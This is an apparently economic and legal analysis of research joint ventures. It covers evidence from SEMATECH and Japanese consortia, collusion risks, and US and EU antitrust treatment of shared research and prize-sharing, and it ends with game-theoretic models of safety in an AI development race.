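When Flamm and Wang reran Irwin and Klenow's analysis in *SEMATECH Revisited*, they found further problems. Twelve of the 71 firms had no direct part in making or designing semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow had also swapped two sets of results and printed one estimate as a fall of 1.04 points instead of 0.01. With the errors corrected, membership still lowered research spending by about 1.5 per cent of sales when larger firms were given more weight, but had almost no effect when all firms were weighted equally. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data. Most of their estimates still showed a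 fall, but its size varied widely with the method and the choice of firms. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

### Less waste or less research?

Even a reliable estimate of the fall in research spending would not show whether the fall was beneficial. In the earlier spillover example, sharing results and setting budgets jointly each cut spending sharply, but only sharing results kept most of the savings in production costs.

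Sharing can also raise spending, as Flamm and Wang point out. Suppose two firms must each spend 90 on preliminary research and then 40 on their own product, which will earn 110. Neither would start alone. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 85 in total and makes a profit, so their combined spending rises from nothing to 170. The profits may also attract other firms, which will do their own research. Irwin and Klenow's prediction that sharing lowers spending therefore holds only if the joint work replaces research that members would have done anyway.

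Other evidence suggests that SEMATECH's members benefited from belonging to it. Irwin and Klenow cite a report that Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. When the government subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining members increased their payments. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for members that mainly sold chips. One would expect this if competition forced chipmakers to pass most of the savings on to buyers.

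Three members left SEMATECH in the early 1990s, complaining that it had moved from developing advanced production methods to giving grants to equipment makers. Less waste is a more likely explanation for the fall in research spending than firms using the consortium to do less research, although the evidence doesn't prove it. Firms might value a consortium that let them all do less research, but SEMATECH was poorly suited to that because it had no control over its members' own budgets.

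Better evidence would include a record of the projects each member dropped after joining, and whether the consortium had taken them over. It would also include how quickly production costs fell, what share of chips were usable, and how soon each new generation of chips arrived, for both members and outsiders. If members' spending fell while these measures kept improving as before, most of the spending they cut was probably duplication. Irwin and Klenow examined growth in output per worker, but their estimates of SEMATECH's effect ranged from slightly below zero to almost 6 percentage points a year, and none was precise enough to be useful.

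### Patents from Japanese consortia

SEMATECH was partly a response to Japanese consortia, and the evidence on those consortia looks more favourable. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that firms that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Part of the benefit came from knowledge passing between members.

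A second study by the same economists, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), used patents to measure results. For about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, they counted members' patents in the fields each consortium targeted, before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined. Patenting rose in both groups, which suggests that the government had picked promising fields or that outsiders learned from the research. Members' patenting rose more, but in the strictest comparison the difference was only about 5 per cent.

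The timing of the patents suggests that members delayed patenting some discoveries. Their patenting advantage over outsiders shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when half of the consortia ended, and then grew again. Before 1990, many patents from joint research had to go to the consortium instead of the firm that made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms therefore waited until the project ended to file.

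Consortia did better when members worked on similar technologies and when the research was more basic. Budget size made little difference. Consortia whose members sold competing products tended to do worse, as theory predicts, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the economists compared members within the same consortium.

Like the SEMATECH study, this one lacks a full record of what firms spent. Members told the researchers that they often ran a parallel programme in their own laboratories if a technology looked profitable. The researchers could not measure these programmes, so some of the extra patents may reflect extra spending instead of better use of money. The parallel programmes also show that joining a consortium doesn't necessarily end duplication.

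The Japanese government often brought together firms that were not direct rivals, and it subsidised their work. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the leading contestants in a race pooled their research without public money.

### What partners do when they may become rivals

The Advanced Technology Program, an American government scheme, paid half the cost of research joint ventures that firms proposed. Adams and Link (2017), in *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures*, used a 2004 survey answered by 397 firms in 142 of the 144 ventures that began between 1991 and 2001. About four-fifths of the firms had earned nothing from new products, and total revenue came to 9 per cent of project budgets. To recover their costs, the ventures would have needed future revenues about 13 times what they had already earned.

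Adams and Link blame potential rivalry. Partners did the research together but turned it into products separately, much like the firms in Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race. Almost a third of participants said that new intellectual property from the venture was unprotected, and ventures with this problem produced fewer patents. Firms most often named a customer as their most important partner, and few named a competitor. But a customer, a supplier or a firm in another line of business can later use the joint results to enter its partner's market.

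These ventures were unlikely to make much money in any case, because the programme existed to fund research with low expected private returns. The study also doesn't compare them with similar projects that firms carried out alone. It gives good reason to doubt that joint research pays for itself, but it doesn't show that the same firms would have done better separately.

Partners in research ventures try to protect themselves through their contracts. For *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski read the agreements that 142 ventures had filed with the American antitrust authorities. In 43 per cent of the ventures, the partners paid an outside organisation to do most of the research, and almost all of these ventures split the cost equally. Only 15 per cent let scientists or engineers move between the partners' laboratories.

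Direct competitors were especially likely to outsource their joint research. For an otherwise average venture, a typical increase in rivalry among the partners raised the chance of outsourcing from 47 to nearly 72 per cent. Rivals were also less willing to exchange staff. When an outside laboratory does the research, no partner can hold back its best people or learn the others' secrets. The partners still save money if each would otherwise have paid for the same work, but they learn little from each other.

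In another 15 per cent of ventures, each partner did its own specialised part of the research and kept the rights to it. Majewski doubts that these ventures avoided much duplication, because the partners might never have attempted each other's parts. The contracts may not be typical, since only 15 per cent of registered ventures submitted one, and they show what firms agreed to do rather than the results. But they suggest that rivals mostly use joint research to share costs, which makes it more likely that any fall in their spending comes from avoiding repeated work.

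### How joint research could raise prices

Competitors that meet to plan research can also talk about prices. They may learn about each other's costs, capacity and product plans, which makes it easier to agree on a price and to notice when a firm breaks the agreement. In an economic model by Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross, forming a venture can itself signal a willingness to cooperate. Kaz Miyagiwa argues that sharing research results can also make it easier to agree on a price by bringing firms' costs closer together, because firms with very different costs disagree about the best price.

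A venture also gives its members something to lose. Suppose two firms without a venture each earn 50 a year by keeping prices high and would each earn 30 if they competed. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns 80 for one year, after which they compete. The market has an even chance of disappearing before each new year, so a firm can expect, on average, one more year of sales after the current one. Undercutting gains a firm 30 now and loses it an expected 20 later, so the price agreement fails.

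Now suppose the two firms also share a research venture that is worth 15 a year to each and lasts as long as the market. If undercutting would end the venture too, the expected loss rises from 20 to 35, and neither firm has a reason to cheat. Even a venture that does useful research may therefore hold a cartel together. Stephen Martin set out this argument formally in 1995. Firms that share several ventures have even more to lose by undercutting each other.

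In other models, however, partners that develop a product jointly may find it harder to keep prices high, according to a review in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022). Restrictions on ventures may also achieve little if firms can still share technology through licences.

Members of research ventures have fixed prices. Samsung, Infineon, Hynix and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines, while a fifth conspirator, Micron, escaped a fine by confessing. Sovinsky notes that these companies had belonged to various research ventures, including SEMATECH. But Micron had left SEMATECH in 1992, years before the conspiracy, and large technology companies belong to so many ventures that some overlap in membership is almost inevitable.

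### Did leniency for cartel members discourage ventures?

Researchers can rarely observe a secret price agreement, so Sovinsky looked for a change that would make collusion riskier without affecting the benefits of joint research. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began granting automatic amnesty to the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began. The next year it offered protection to individuals who came forward on their own. Applications for amnesty rose from about one a year to more than one a month. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have changed whether they joined.

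*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* is Sovinsky's study of American ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. It estimates that the policy reduced a firm's probability of joining a venture by an average of 41 per cent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 per cent among telecommunications firms and 33 per cent among petroleum refiners. The reported ranges around these averages are wide, from 20 to 94 per cent in telecommunications. An earlier version of the paper gave an average fall of 30 per cent. Sovinsky began the work with Eric Helland, and other papers cite early versions as Goeree and Helland.

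In the same year as the leniency reform, Congress extended its protection for registered research ventures to joint production, which should have encouraged firms to join. Sovinsky argues that this makes the fall more striking. But other things also changed in the 1990s, including the rules that had kept local and long-distance telephone companies out of each other's markets. Firms that had never fixed prices may also have become more cautious, because their lawyers had a reason to discourage meetings with competitors once any employee of any partner could win immunity by reporting a conversation about prices. The results are consistent with some ventures having supported collusion, but they don't show how many did or whether prices rose.

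### What happened to members' market shares

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010; final version 2014) looked for signs of collusion in market shares. Consortium members whose costs fall can sell more and take customers from outsiders, whereas members that collude sell less to keep the price up and lose some customers to outsiders.

For example, three firms make the same product at a unit cost of 50. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 110 minus their total output. Two of them then form a research joint venture.

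| What the two members do | Their combined market share | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Compete, with no cost savings | 67% | 65.0 |
| Cut their unit costs by 8 and compete | 78% | 61.0 |
| Collude, with no cost savings | 50% | 70.0 |
| Cut their unit costs by 8 and collude | 59% | 67.3 |
| Cut their unit costs by 20 and collude | 71% | 63.3 |

In this model, the members' share falls whenever the venture raises the price and rises whenever it lowers the price. A falling share is therefore a sign of collusion and harm to customers, but a rising share does not rule out collusion. In the last row, the price is lower than before the venture, but it would have fallen to 55 if the members had cut their costs and competed.

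Duso and colleagues applied this test to firms in 785 registered American ventures between 1985 and 1999. On average, joining a venture had no significant effect on market share. Firms gained share if none of their partners competed with them, and lost share if some did. The loss became a concern when a firm's ventures connected it with about 18 per cent or more of its direct competitors. The average firm with any such connections reached 14.8 per cent, so many firms stayed below that level.

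Companies were often connected to their competitors through several ventures. In 1999, for example, the oil company Chevron took part in research ventures with nine of its 31 competitors, but with no more than five in any one venture. An authority that reviewed each venture separately could easily miss the size of the whole network.

Members can also lose market share without having agreed on prices. They may lose valuable knowledge to each other, as Adams and Link found, or a joint budget may hold back their research until outsiders overtake them. Duso and colleagues allow for differences in research spending, but that doesn't fully rule out these explanations. They also had to define competitors by broad industry codes. The typical industry in their data had 34 firms, many of which probably did not compete for the same customers.

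A laboratory experiment can avoid some of these difficulties, because the researcher decides who may cooperate and can observe prices directly. Duso and colleagues report that Sigrid Suetens ran such an experiment in 2008 and found that cooperation in research did make price collusion easier. This is the most direct evidence that research cooperation leads to collusion. But real companies have to coordinate with more competitors than participants in a small laboratory group do, and they risk fines and prison sentences if they try to fix prices.

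### Partners that do not compete

One reply to these worries is that many ventures join firms that sell in different markets. A chip maker and its equipment supplier have no common price to fix, and both gain if the research succeeds. The market-share evidence supports this reply, since firms whose partners were not competitors gained customers. Adams and Link also expect ventures between suppliers and customers to do better than those between potential rivals. But in Duso and colleagues' data, participating firms had at least one direct competitor among their partners in about 60 per cent of the yearly observations.

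The reply is least helpful for a research race, because firms seeking the same invention usually hope to sell it to the same customers. They can reduce the danger of collusion on prices by limiting their joint work to basic research, which is far from the setting of prices and is where the Japanese consortia did best. They can also hire an outside laboratory, as rivals in Majewski's sample often did. Their own staff then have fewer reasons to meet, although the firms must still agree on a budget.

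## Competition law on pooled research and pooled profits

Competition law covers an agreement between competitors on a research budget even if they never discuss prices. American and European law both allow for joint research, but they give firms much less freedom to share profits or agree to slow their research. In the race models, however, a well-chosen payment to the loser leads to the same pace of research as a joint budget.

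### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so American courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They usually judge an agreement under the rule of reason, which weighs its harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff has to prove the harm in a particular market, both sides hire economists, and the case can take years.

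Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff only has to prove that the firms made the agreement, and the firms cannot defend the price they fixed as fair. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained in *California v. Safeway, Inc* (2011) that this rule applies only when judges have enough experience with a type of agreement to predict confidently that the rule of reason would condemn it. Courts take a "quick look", which falls between the two rules, at agreements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. The defendants must then show some benefit to customers before the court will examine the market in detail.

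The court's choice of rule matters because the penalties for losing are severe. A customer who proves that an illegal agreement cost it $10 million can normally recover $30 million plus legal costs. Each firm in the agreement is liable for the whole sum and has no right to make the others contribute. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for individuals, but in practice it does so only for clear per se violations.

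American courts judge cooperation mainly by its effect on customers, whereas the social optimum in the race models also includes the firms' profits. Suppose that in the worked example with a prize of 100, customers would gain a further 20 from the invention. Moving from the race to the joint optimum raises the firms' combined value by 3.5, but customers lose about 1.8 because they wait longer for the invention. Society gains on balance, but a court that looked only at customers would see a loss. The firms would have a better case if they could show that cooperation also helped customers, for instance by freeing a laboratory to try a different approach.

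### What the joint-venture statute protects

By the early 1980s many people in Washington believed that the threat of triple damages was keeping American firms out of research consortia like those in Japan. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. In 1993 Congress extended the law to joint production, and in 2004 to organisations that write technical standards.

The amended law, the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), defines a joint venture broadly. The definition covers experiments, theoretical work, engineering tests, prototypes, production, and the exchange of research information. The partners may run a shared laboratory, apply for patents, and license their results. They don't have to form a company, since a contract between two firms is enough.

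A court must judge any venture that fits the definition under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, and must consider its effects on competition in research as well as in products. The court must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, so a venture between two American laboratories may look less harmful if strong foreign ones remain outside it. The partners get this protection whether or not they notify the government.

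Partners can also limit the damages they might owe by notifying the government of their venture. They have 90 days from signing to send the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission a notice that names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a short announcement, normally within 30 days. After that, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual loss, with interest and legal costs, so the customer in the earlier example would get about $10 million instead of $30 million. The same limit applies to claims brought by states or under state law. A plaintiff who sues frivolously or in bad faith may have to pay the partners' legal costs.

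The agencies can still sue partners who have filed a notice, and a court can still order the partners to stop, because a notice is not an approval. The limit on damages applies only to suits that begin after the notice takes effect and concern conduct the notice covers. Joint production qualifies only if the main facilities are in the United States and any foreign partners come from countries that treat American firms equally well.

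The statute's exclusions matter more for a research race. The statute doesn't protect agreements to divide a market, or exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Nor does it protect clauses that restrict members' other research, unless the partners reasonably need them to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results.

Suppose A and B from the drug example open a joint laboratory. They may set its budget together, and they can probably agree to keep a scientist who has seen B's confidential data off A's competing project for a time. But a cap on what each spends in its own laboratory protects no secrets and falls outside the statute. SEMATECH avoided this problem because it left its members' own budgets alone. A committee that sets the budgets of two separate laboratories, as in the models of pooled budgets, is much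 more exposed to legal challenge. A and B could argue that both laboratories belong to the venture, so neither is doing "other" research, but the argument would be weak unless they had really combined the work.

A clause outside the statute can still be legal, because courts have long accepted some restraints that a legitimate joint project needs. If partners were reluctant to send their best researchers, as they were at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, they could argue that a ban on competing projects would make everyone commit to the shared one. But they would have to defend the ban under ordinary antitrust law and would face triple damages if they lost.

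The 2004 amendment has a similar gap. It protects an organisation that develops voluntary standards through an open process, with balanced interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus, but it does not protect the companies that take part. If those companies used a safety standard to exclude a competitor, customers and competitors could still sue them for triple damages.

### Two cases on shared profits

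Pure prize-sharing involves no joint work, so it fits none of the purposes in the joint-venture statute. Its legality depends on ordinary antitrust law. The closest cases involve newspapers and supermarkets.

Before 1940 the two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, competed hard. The *Star* made about $26,000 a year and the *Citizen* lost about $24,000. They then agreed to keep separate newsrooms and hand the rest of the business to a jointly owned company, which set the prices of both papers and divided the profits in a fixed ratio. Neither paper nor its owners could start a competing business in the county. Combined profits rose from $27,531 in 1940 to more than $1.7 million in 1964.

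In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that all three parts of an agreement between two newspapers broke the Sherman Act. It called the price-fixing illegal per se. It reasoned that pooling profits in a fixed ratio "at least reduces incentives to compete" for readers and advertisers, since a paper that wins an advertiser from the other must put the money into the common pool. The Court did not expressly call the pooling illegal per se, and it considered the pooling alongside price-fixing, so the decision leaves some doubt about how the law treats firms that only share profits.

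The newspapers' main defence was that the *Citizen* had been about to fail. The Supreme Court replied that the *Citizen*'s owners had never tried to sell it, and asked why the *Star* would have shared its profits with a competitor that was about to fail. Firms that share a prize would face a similar question. Firm A promises to pay firm B because B might win, so the payment is evidence that the two are serious competitors. In 1970 Congress passed a law allowing many such arrangements between newspapers when one of them was in financial trouble.

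The supermarket case began with a labour dispute in Southern California in 2003. Albertsons, Ralphs and Safeway's Vons expected the union to picket one chain at a time and drive its customers to the others. Together with Food 4 Less, a division of Ralphs, they agreed that any chain whose sales rose above its usual share during a strike would pay 15 per cent of the extra revenue to the rest. The strike lasted about four and a half months. The union soon withdrew its pickets from Ralphs, which paid the other two chains about $146 million.

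An executive involved in the agreement said that 15 per cent was meant to approximate the profit on each extra dollar of sales. A chain that took $100 of sales from another would therefore have earned about $15 and handed over the same amount. California argued that this was the same kind of arrangement as the Tucson agreement and that the court should condemn it without a full inquiry.

Most of the eleven Ninth Circuit judges who heard the case disagreed. The agreement would end two weeks after the strike, and customers who left during it might never come back, so each chain still had a reason to compete. Other grocers, including Costco and Trader Joe's, also held between about a quarter and just under half of the market, depending on the city. The Tucson papers, by contrast, had the whole market and a fifty-year agreement. The judges therefore said the chains' agreement should be assessed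 under the rule of reason. They also rejected the chains' claim that labour law exempted them from competition law.

Three judges would have condemned the agreement without a full inquiry. Stephen Reinhardt, writing for them, argued that a short agreement covering most of a market does less harm than a long one covering all of it, but still does harm. Raymond Fisher voted with the majority but doubted that the agreement had left the chains' incentives unchanged. Brunell's *Ninth Circuit Gets It Half Right* reports that the American Antitrust Institute also thought the agreement inherently suspect. No court completed the inquiry that the majority called for, because California had given up its rule-of-reason claim in order to appeal. *Safeway* therefore doesn't establish that sharing revenue is lawful, even during a strike.

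### How a court might see a shared prize

A and B would find it hard to use the supermarkets' arguments. The supermarkets could say that they kept competing despite the payments, but a prize-sharing contract succeeds only if it weakens each laboratory's reason to hurry, and A and B would probably have written that purpose down. The 75–25 contract in the worked example would also last five years on average, and it works best when every serious contestant signs it.

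A and B could also point out that the winner still keeps three-quarters of the prize, and so has good reason to do research. Judges have also seen few contracts of this kind, which makes the per se rule harder to justify. A court might well choose the rule of reason, but A and B would then have to show a benefit to customers, and money saved on research would count for little unless customers shared in it.

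The form of the payment could also affect the outcome. A fixed sum due when the winner receives its patent would not change the price the winner later charges. A continuing share of the profits could be more harmful, because a loser that sold a competing drug would have less reason to take customers from the winner. The parties could also give the loser a licence instead of cash. The joint-venture statute covers licensing the results of joint research, but it would not protect a licence between two entirely separate laboratories.

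### When carmakers agreed to hold back

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their joint work on pollution controls. The carmakers had worked together on these since the 1950s, and a royalty-free cross-licence of 1955 let each use what the others discovered. The government alleged that they used this programme to avoid competing, and that they agreed to fit new devices only on dates that suited them all. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although they were able to do so a year earlier. Even without such agreements, the cross-licence would have weakened the incentive to race, much as splitting a prize equally does.

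The carmakers settled in October 1969 by accepting a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiate. They paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. They promised to end the cross-licence, to stop restraining one another's work on pollution controls, and to license their existing patents to anyone free of charge. Because there was no trial, the case left open whether the per se rule covers an agreement to delay technology. Farmers later sued the carmakers over crops damaged by smog, but in 1973 the Ninth Circuit held that they could not claim damages because they did not take part in the market where the carmakers had restrained competition. Some of the people a delay harms most may therefore have no claim.

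Half a century later, the European Commission ruled on similar conduct. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but this requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to develop these systems. Between June 2009 and October 2014, they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged estimates of how much fluid their cars would use. This left them with much less reason to compete on cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

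The Commission treated this as an infringement "by object", so it did not have to prove any actual effect on the market. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* reports that the companies could not defend themselves by saying they had never put the agreement into practice. Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It dropped a second allegation, about particle filters for petrol engines, for lack of evidence.

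The companies could continue some of their joint work. In a letter to the carmakers in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the head of its competition department listed cooperation that the department saw no reason to act against. The carmakers had developed software for dosing the fluid, standardised the filler neck so that any bottle would fit, and set minimum quality requirements for parts. The department accepted the minimum requirements because each company could set stricter ones. The carmakers had also concentrated their joint work on liquid systems, which the department accepted because each remained free to develop other technologies. It also accepted a common position on future legislation, provided that the companies did not use the discussions to coordinate their market conduct.

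The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision, but it is useful guidance for firms in a race. They may agree on a minimum that each is free to exceed, but agreeing not to exceed it creates legal problems.

### Output limits and the safety defence

A court can strike down an agreement to limit competition even after considering the arguments for it, as the Supreme Court did in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The body that runs American college sports had capped the total number of televised football games and each team's appearances, and it barred colleges from selling their own games. Limits on output and price are usually illegal per se. The Court instead applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot offer a football season without agreeing on some things, such as the rules of play and who may take part.

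The plan still failed because it reduced the number of games on television and raised their price, and the association could not show that it needed the limits to protect attendance or keep the teams evenly matched. Similarly, research partners have to agree on what their joint laboratory will do, but that doesn't mean they have to limit everyone's total research.

Safety is also difficult to use as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger people who used their buildings and bridges. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that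 competition itself is unreasonable". An industry that thinks competition makes its products dangerous must ask Congress for an exemption.

The decision leaves some room for cooperation on safety. Firms can argue that a joint testing programme improves their products or helps customers compare them, since these are benefits to competition. They cannot argue simply that customers will be safer if the firms compete less. In the race models, a slowdown helps society if racing harms outsiders enough, but an American court cannot approve a private agreement for that reason alone.

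### The European exemption for research agreements

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Unlike the American per se rule, it allows a defence for any agreement, although firms that fix prices almost never succeed with it. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and does not let the parties eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Firms must judge for themselves whether their agreements meet these conditions.

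The European Commission exempts whole categories of agreement in advance. Its current rules for research agreements, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), took effect in July 2023 and last until June 2035. American firms have less official guidance because the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and began an inquiry into possible replacements only in 2026.

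The EU exemption covers research that firms carry out together, give to a third party or divide among themselves by speciality, as well as research that one firm pays another to do. If the partners are competitors, their combined market share must not exceed 25 per cent when they sign the agreement, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* explains. Two drug companies with 15 and 8 per cent of the sales of existing treatments would qualify, while companies with 15 and 12 per cent would not. The second pair could still defend their agreement on its own merits, and the Commission does not presume it illegal.

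The exemption lasts for the length of the research project. If the partners also exploit the results jointly, it continues for seven years after the first product goes on sale, according to Mondaq, a legal information site. This gives them time to earn back their investment before a high share of the new market can end the exemption. After the seven years, the exemption continues only while their combined market share stays below the limit.

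All partners must have full access to the final results for further research and for commercial use. They may charge one another for access, but not so much that they effectively prevent it. If they plan to exploit the results separately, they must also share any existing know-how that a partner cannot do without. Partners that specialise, for example with one making the product and another selling it, may limit access accordingly.

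A prize-sharing contract between separate laboratories fails these tests because the laboratories do no joint or paid-for research, and the loser gets money instead of access to the invention. A and B would have to satisfy the four conditions of Article 101 on their own. If the contract mainly delayed the drug and saved the firms money, the hardest condition to meet would be that consumers share in the benefit.

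Some clauses remove the exemption from the whole agreement. Partners may not fix prices for outsiders and, with some exceptions, may not limit output or sales. They may not stop each other from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint project is over. During the project, they may agree not to run competing projects in the same field. European law is more generous here than the American joint-venture statute, which protects a ban on members' other research only if the ban is needed to safeguard information. A lesser violation, such as forbidding a partner to challenge the other's patents after the project ends, removes the exemption only from that clause, provided the rest of the agreement can stand without it.

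Oddly, the market-share limit may not apply to two firms seeking the first treatment for a disease, even if theirs are the only two laboratories in the race. The limit applies only to competitors, and two firms count as competitors only if each already sells a product that the new one could improve or replace, or would probably start to sell one within three years. With a first treatment, there may be no such product, so the firms can qualify for the exemption whatever their market share.

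The Commission first proposed to close this gap by requiring at least three other comparable research efforts, but it dropped the idea. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) thought the requirement would have made the exemption less practical. Firms often keep early research secret, so partners could have found it hard to count their competitors. The Commission instead kept the power to withdraw the exemption from an agreement that would substantially restrict competition to innovate in a particular field. A venture that ended the only race for a drug would be an obvious candidate for withdrawal, but the partners could rely on the exemption until the Commission acted.

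The table ranks the main kinds of agreement by their legal risk for firms in the same race. Courts have not ruled on most of them in that setting, so the risk levels are inferences from the statutes and cases above.

| Agreement | United States | European Union | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research, with each firm free to do its own | Rule of reason; single damages after notification | Exempt if the partners meet the share limit and access conditions | Low |
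| A minimum safety standard that each firm may exceed | The statute protects the standards body but not the companies | The car emissions letter accepted similar minimum requirements | Low, if the standard does not exclude competitors |
| A joint laboratory for part of the research | Rule of reason; single damages after notification | Exempt up to 25 per cent of the market, or with no limit if the partners are not competing suppliers | Low to moderate |
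| A royalty-free cross-licence between separate laboratories | Usually rule of reason, but the smog decree ended one | Needs individual assessment unless it forms part of joint research | Moderate |
| A joint laboratory that replaces the partners' own | The ban on other research may fall outside the statute | Partners may ban competing projects in the same field until the joint project ends | Moderate to high |
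| A payment from the winner to the losers | Outside the statute; *Citizen Publishing* is a warning and *Safeway* offers limited help | Outside the exemption; consumers must share in the benefit | High and uncertain |
| A cap on each firm's research, or an agreed launch date | Outside the statute; possibly illegal per se, and safety alone is no defence | Probably an infringement by object, as in the car emissions case | Very high |

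## AI race models with a shared prize and a shared danger

The loser in the drug example lost money, but the winner's drug did not harm it in any other way. Many people who build advanced AI fear that a badly made system could be a catastrophe for everyone, including the company that finished second. If they are right, a race wastes money and may also destroy the prize. Sharing the prize could then also help by making competitors more careful.

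### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

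A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.2, which is also roughly the payoff it could then expect. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

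*s* − 0.2 ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the enmity is 0.25, it chooses 0.8, and the chance falls to 20 per cent.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. If the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 23 per cent with two teams and 45 per cent with five. Information about capabilities can also increase the danger, because teams that know they are close take more risks. If no team knew any capabilities, including its own, two teams in this example would choose full safety, and five would run a risk of only 20 per cent.

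### Pledging part of the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make the race safer.

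Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *d* be the part of a donated dollar's value that a firm regards as lost. A firm with a *d* of 0.2 values each donated dollar at 80 cents, whichever firm donates it. If there is no disaster, winning is then worth 1 − *td*, and losing is worth (1 − *t*)*e* less than that. A firm that cuts safety in order to win risks everything it would have won, so the gap matters only in proportion to the winner's payoff. The effective enmity is therefore

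*e*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

The table applies this to the two teams above, with an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 and a *d* of 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.28 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65 per cent | 0.20 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

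The leader does best by pledging 65 per cent of the prize, the smallest share that makes full safety worthwhile. Without the pledge, it would probably have had no prize to share.

The same reasoning suggests that a payment to the loser would work too, although Bova and colleagues don't model one. If the winner promised its rival a sixth of the prize, the leader could again choose full safety and would keep 0.83 of the prize. The donation is slightly better for both firms here only because both value the cause so highly. If they valued a donated dollar at 50 cents, the smallest fully safe pledge would leave the leader with about 0.63, so it would rather pay its rival.

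Before anyone knows who is ahead, two firms in the 23 per cent example each expect a payoff of 0.58 without a pledge. A pledge to donate the whole prize would guarantee full safety and give each firm 1 − *d*, so they would sign if *d* were no more than 0.42. Five firms would each expect only 0.33 without a pledge, so they would sign if *d* were no more than 0.67. At a *d* of 0.67, they would rather see a rival keep the prize than see it donated, but a disaster would be worse for them than either.

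Once the firms know who leads, the leader decides whether they sign a pledge, because the others gain from any pledge the leader would accept. A leader that would otherwise choose safety *s* will accept some pledge if *d* is no more than 1/(1 + *s*), which is 0.71 for the leader in the table. Bova and colleagues find that firms often have more reason to sign at this stage than earlier, and conclude that firms that signed early would have no incentive to leave once they learned their positions.

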